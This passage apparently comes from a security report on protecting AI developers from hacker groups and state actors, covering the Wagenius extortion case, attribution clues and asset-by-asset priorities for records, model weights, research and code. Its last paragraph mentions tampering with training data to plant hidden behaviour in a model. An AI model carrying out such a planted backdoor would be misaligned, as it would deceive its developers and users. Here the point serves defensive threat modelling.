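A state could pay a fluent English speaker from an online group to phone an AI developer's help desk, or to apply for a data-labelling job, and leave the rest of the attack to its own hackers. This would combine social engineering, the skill these groups are best at, with a state's patience, which they mostly lack. No public case appears to show this happening to an AI developer.

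A member of an online group can also approach a state. Cameron Wagenius, a US Army communications specialist, belonged to a trio of hackers that extorted dozens of companies. The US Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Pleads Guilty to Hacking and Extortion Scheme* says he and others defrauded at least ten organisations between April 2023 and December 2024. The trio's victims included the phone company AT&T, from which hackers took records covering roughly 110 million people.

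In November 2024, Wagenius spent more than two weeks trying to sell stolen information by email to what he believed was a foreign country's military intelligence service. Days after the exchange apparently ended, he searched online for "can hacking be treason", according to Krebs on Security (2025). Investigators did not confirm that the email address belonged to an intelligence service (*21-Year-Old Soldier Hacked Databases, Threatened to Leak Stolen Data, Feds Say*, 2025). The case therefore shows that a young extortionist was willing to sell to a foreign state, but it does not show that any state bought the information.

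AT&T had reportedly paid a hacker $370,000 to delete the stolen records. Months later, Wagenius was apparently demanding another $500,000 from the company while looking for a buyer in a foreign intelligence service. A company that pays a ransom can't know who else has received an offer. An amateur's theft from an AI developer may therefore lead to some of the harm a state could do. If one in five successful amateur break-ins in the worked example led to a sale to a state, and each sale added as much harm as a state's own break-in, the expected loss from amateurs before the better login would rise from 10 to 16.

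Who counts as a state actor is also unclear. Uren notes that commercial companies routinely carry out China's cyber espionage, because its intelligence agencies accept less control in exchange for deniability and more intelligence. The Board warned that states also copy the attacks on outsourcing contractors, so a defender who sees one in progress may be unable to tell who is behind it.

Even experts with time to study the evidence have to rely on small clues. The Hacker News quotes Etay Maor, a researcher at the security firm Cato Networks, on the date of ShinyHunters' post about the FBI. He noticed that it was dated 23 September, although the news broke in the United States on the 22nd. Maor thought the date might point to Asia but said it was not definitive. A computer set to Greenwich time could have produced the same date, depending on the hour.

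### Which attacker to plan for first, asset by asset

Amateurs should take priority over states in protecting staff and customer records. Online groups have stolen such records many times, often through a contractor, and can make money from them quickly. States usually want information about particular people, such as officials or dissidents. Stored chatbot conversations are a partial exception, because a single dissident's conversations could be very valuable to a government. Access limits that stop a bribed support worker would also hinder a spy in the same job.

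A developer restricting access to a model should first close the routes that amateurs have used, mainly because this takes little effort. Named accounts and a check on every request would have made the Mythos incident much harder to carry out. The developer should then plan for a state getting someone hired by a partner or supplier, since a state could do more harm than amateurs with the same two weeks of access.

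Developers protecting model weights should give priority to states, which have more ways to reach the weights and can do more with them in secret. A developer still needs defences against criminals and insiders, because it has to finish RAND's level 3 before it can reach level 4. The risk of a public leak is another reason to take bribed employees seriously, especially if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

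Research ideas are most useful to those with the chips and experts to apply them, so a developer should protect them first against states and rival companies. It should protect ordinary source code first against online groups, which steal it often. It can make code theft less likely to expose its most valuable research by keeping that research out of repositories that all its engineers can read.

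Tampering with training data is mainly a threat from states. Someone who planted hidden behaviour in a model might have to wait months for its release and could not boast about it in the meantime. The attackers who tampered with the LiteLLM software instead used it to steal passwords and keys immediately, which is much closer to what these groups usually want.
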